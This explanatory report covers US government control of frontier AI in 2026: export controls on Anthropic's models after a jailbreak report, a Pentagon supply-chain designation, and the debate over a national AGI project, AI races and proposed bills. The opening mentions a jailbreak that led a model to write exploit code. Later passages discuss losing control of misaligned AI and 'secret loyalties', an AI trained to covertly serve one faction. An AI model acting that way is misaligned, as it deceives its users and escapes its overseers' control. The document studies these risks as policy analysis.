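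Anthropic disclosed on 30 June that the report prompting the order came from Amazon researchers and that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless requests.

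#### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls, even though it had stronger safeguards. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the models, because it had approved the users of Mythos 5, while anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

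On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands. Public access returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

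#### What remains disputed

The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government has not published its own assessment. It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Sacks and the unnamed official both say it did, but Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

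The legal basis is doubtful as well. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether using a model remotely is an export. A remote user receives only the answers, not the weights or the code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left less for a court to decide.

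Four members of Congress (2026), from both parties, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the consultation that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what would have to happen before he lifted the order. Kessler partly answered the first question in July, when he testified that there had been no review by other agencies and that, in his view, the law did not require one. The department has published no general standard for when it will impose or lift such controls.

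### From voluntary testing to something like a licence

Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. A company may still decline to show the government its model, but it now knows that BIS could limit the model's distribution after release, which makes the scheme hard to call voluntary.

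By October the administration had written a review framework but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework itself, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Under a published licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to do to get permission.

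### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the export controls were imposed. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

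Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

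The designation punished Anthropic for its terms of sale but did not change them. The company lost an important customer but could still sell to everyone else. The export controls had far more force because they affected all its customers.

### The autumn of 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report, so any recommendations should arrive in early 2027.

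In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after both companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The reported request is milder than an export order, but it concerns a more basic matter, which is what the labs may investigate and not only what they may release.

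### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the labs have not merged and are still rivals. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which suggests it does not expect the government to absorb it soon. Trump has not declared a national emergency over AI.

There is no central project to build AGI either. The closest thing in name is the Genesis Mission, a science programme that Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal data so that researchers can use AI on problems in fields such as energy and materials. AI companies take part as partners and still run their own research.

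Aschenbrenner was more accurate about what would alarm Washington. Hacking was one of the triggers he suggested, and fear of a model's hacking ability led to the government's strongest intervention so far. His scare quotes around "voluntarily" also fit the commitments Anthropic made while its main product was under export control. But officials responded by restricting releases and asking for early access, which is closer to licensing than to merging the labs. He could still be right about a merger, because the period he gave for the project has only just begun.

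## Objections about democracy and concentrated power, and the replies

Critics began responding to the case for a government AGI project within weeks of Aschenbrenner's essay, long before Washington had restricted any model. They worry about what treating AI as an emergency would do to a democracy, and about how rival governments would respond. Most of them also don't want to leave superintelligence to the labs.

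### Does the alarm create the emergency?

The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argued in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring itself about. Officials who believe that national survival depends on superintelligence will race to build it even if no rival is racing. Rivals will respond, and the race will then seem to prove the officials right.

The author backs this up with a word count. Aschenbrenner's series mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about the danger AGI itself poses to humanity. This suggests that Aschenbrenner put national survival ahead of humanity's. It does not make him wrong, and he hardly overlooked the danger from AGI, since he used to work on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems.

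The argument draws on Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, which studied ten attempts to get governments to treat something as a threat to all humanity, from the atomic bomb to biodiversity loss. The attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as one of national security instead. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union would not stop building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons were more successful.

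However, the incentive to compete may lead governments to treat an issue as a national-security matter, rather than the reverse. Repairing the ozone layer gave no country a military advantage, so governments had little reason to compete over it. If superintelligence would decide wars, governments will probably treat it as a national-security matter however writers frame it. Sears's cases suggest that thinking in national terms is dangerous, but not that anyone could persuade governments to stop.

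A forecast can also be persuasive and true. In June 2026, officials said they acted because they feared what a particular model could do to computer systems. They could have feared this without reading Aschenbrenner.

His claim that a state project is coming regardless is harder to defend. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms and keep secret only the last steps, such as the design of a bomber. Whether AI will be similar depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If an army must add a lot of secret data and software, the state can guard those additions and leave the model to the company. But if the model is dangerous without them, the state has a reason to guard the model itself.

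Rising costs may not force a merger either. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a group that studies advanced AI, points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can cover its costs even after splitting the revenue. It adds that the government could be heavily involved through defence contracts without merging the projects. The critics are therefore right that a government project is a choice that has to be justified, but they have not shown that the danger motivating it is imaginary.

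### Control without published rules

Four days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticised Trump's June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rule-making and accountability. *The Captured Exception*, an essay written after the letter, goes further and treats the order and the letter as two halves of one method, in which the administration declined to set a general licensing rule and so kept its freedom to decide each case as it liked.

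The author draws on Schmitt and Agamben but gets a more useful test from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who described ways an official command can fail to be law. In the author's view, the letter failed in four of these ways: it singled out one company, gave no public reason, demanded an impossible nationality check and contradicted the voluntary policy of ten days earlier.

American export controls also rested on emergency powers for 17 years. The law behind them lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going by declaring and renewing a national emergency until Congress passed a permanent act in 2018. The government has also treated software as a weapon before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so a cryptographer who wanted to publish source code had to consider registering as an arms dealer. A federal appeals panel called the licensing scheme an impermissible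 prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. The court later withdrew that opinion, but the government had dropped the classification by the turn of the century.

The author leaves open whether AI differs from encryption. It clearly does in one respect, because anyone could copy encryption code, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 everywhere in one evening. Controls that failed on encryption may work very well on a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

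The author's claim that "The exception has become the system" goes too far. The letter relied on an act of Congress, courts could still review it on narrow grounds, and Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. This falls far short of the unlimited authority Schmitt had in mind. Yet Lutnick both imposed the controls and decided when to end them, before any court had ruled on them.

Defenders of state control can answer that private control is worse. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the head of a frontier lab to an American president with nuclear weapons, since each is one person whose decisions could harm millions. Voters can remove the president but not the head of the lab. Aschenbrenner also relies on the long record of constitutional checks on armed force.

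The nuclear comparison is awkward for him, though, because the president can order a launch alone. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. The analogy is also weak because much of the danger from AI comes from people misusing models that companies have released, whereas no government offers its warheads to the public. Rules for launching nuclear weapons are therefore little help in deciding whether to release a model.

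An elected government has a better claim than any company to control superintelligence, but being elected does not justify keeping its criteria secret. If Congress authorised the same power with published standards, time limits and a right of appeal, this objection would be much weaker.

### When nobody is left to refuse

Constitutional checks on armed force depend heavily on people who can refuse an order. Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive who no longer needs employees applies equally to a president who no longer needs soldiers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage at home, making a coup far more likely to succeed. To preserve the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders, the system itself would have to put moral or constitutional principles above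 its operators' instructions. They doubt that a fast, secret project could get this right.

Merging the labs would remove another check. Forethought's researchers point out that rival labs have both the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. The researchers worry about secret loyalties, where somebody trains an AI system to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve everyone. Competing labs also have to sell their best systems to keep up, so the public gets to use those systems, whereas a monopoly could keep its best system to itself. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably become more closely tied to the White House than several would.

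A state could also become oppressive without a coup. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow the idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one. AGI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. Cheap monitoring could let officials punish every minor offence, although many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, for example, an American regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software for rolling through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. In the other direction, private groups with AGI could overwhelm the state's authority. This risk is a reason for some public control, and Hammond called in 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

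Supporters of a single project reply that it would be easier to guard, coordinate and stop. Labs that no longer compete have less reason to cut corners, and one order could halt them all. More projects also mean more chances that one of them builds a system nobody can control. Forethought's researchers take these benefits seriously but think other effects could cancel many of them:

| Claimed benefit | What could cancel it |
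|---|---|
| Less racing among American labs | Regulation could slow separate labs too, and competition sometimes rewards safety |
| A bigger lead over China from pooled computing power | Bureaucracy could slow the project, and China could merge its own labs |
| Better protection against theft | A single target could attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| More time to pause at the dangerous moment | Politicians who founded a project to beat China would find it hard to stop |

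They conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress how unsure they are. Their conclusion depends partly on putting the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. Somebody who put it at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for having only one project to shut down. People will also disagree about whether it is bad for bureaucracy to slow the project, since those racing China will want speed and those afraid of losing control will welcome the delay.

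A carefully designed project would be less dangerous, for example one that did only basic training and safety testing, then shared its models with private companies that adapt them and sell access. But a project with huge power could ignore such rules, and Forethought's researchers say they have seen no convincing plan to prevent that. The most serious gap in the case for a merger is that its supporters have found nothing to replace the restraint competitors place on each other simply by existing.

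### Starting the race it is meant to win

Katzke and Futerman's main argument starts from their opponents' premises. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and governments understand this, then China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would therefore have a reason to stop the project early, perhaps by cyberattack or by bombing data centres.

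They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger and find a problem with each. If China did not grasp what superintelligence means, it would not be racing, and the Americans would have no reason to race either. If the United States tried to hide the project, the electricity and equipment it needs would make that very hard. If China held off because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the technology.

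Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. Each state likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged to match that description, look like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If *p* is the chance that China races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is therefore better unless *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%. That threshold is high, but it depends on the assumed payoffs. If being left behind were worth −50 instead of 0, racing would be better once *p* passed about 14%. If winning alone were worth more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

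Much of the dispute is about how much winning alone would be worth. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be worth a great deal, because the winner could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States gain that monopoly without a war. They also quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

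In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build the system.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But a visible intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds, and a race would make any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous. The three also doubt that the race has begun. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has let Nvidia, the chip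 designer, sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country that believed it was racing for survival would be unlikely to do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. The best reply is that neither side could trust the other to keep one. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but that looks doubtful in 2026, when the leading labs train their most capable systems as commercial products. Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty might therefore allow years of safety research without permanently preventing superintelligence.

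This objection is about racing, but a state can take control of AI without racing. A government that signed a treaty to limit AI development would need firm control over its own labs to comply.

### Public control through ordinary law

Congress could create that power without an emergency or a merged lab. Its members have put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal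 safety standards.

These proposals go furthest towards meeting the objection about secret discretion, because Congress would debate the powers in public and companies could read the law in advance. The regulator would still sit in the department that sent the June letter, so much would depend on whether it had to publish its standards and reasons. The bills would also leave rival labs in place, and none requires anyone to declare that the nation's survival is at stake. They do less about the international race, since limiting the speed of American labs might ease it or might give China the lead. They also don't fully answer Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulation is too slow, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in the crisis he expects.

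An allied project would put some of the checks outside the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments could develop AGI together, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. One model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Rose Hadshar of Forethought has discussed voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable. Allies with real votes and their own staff inside the project would make a secret American coup harder. But it would still be a single project, and if it excluded China, Beijing would have much the same reason to fear it.

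Forethought's 2024 note describes a more modest option in which several labs remain, but each needs a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The labs could still expose each other's misconduct, and the central body could halt them all without having a superintelligence of its own.
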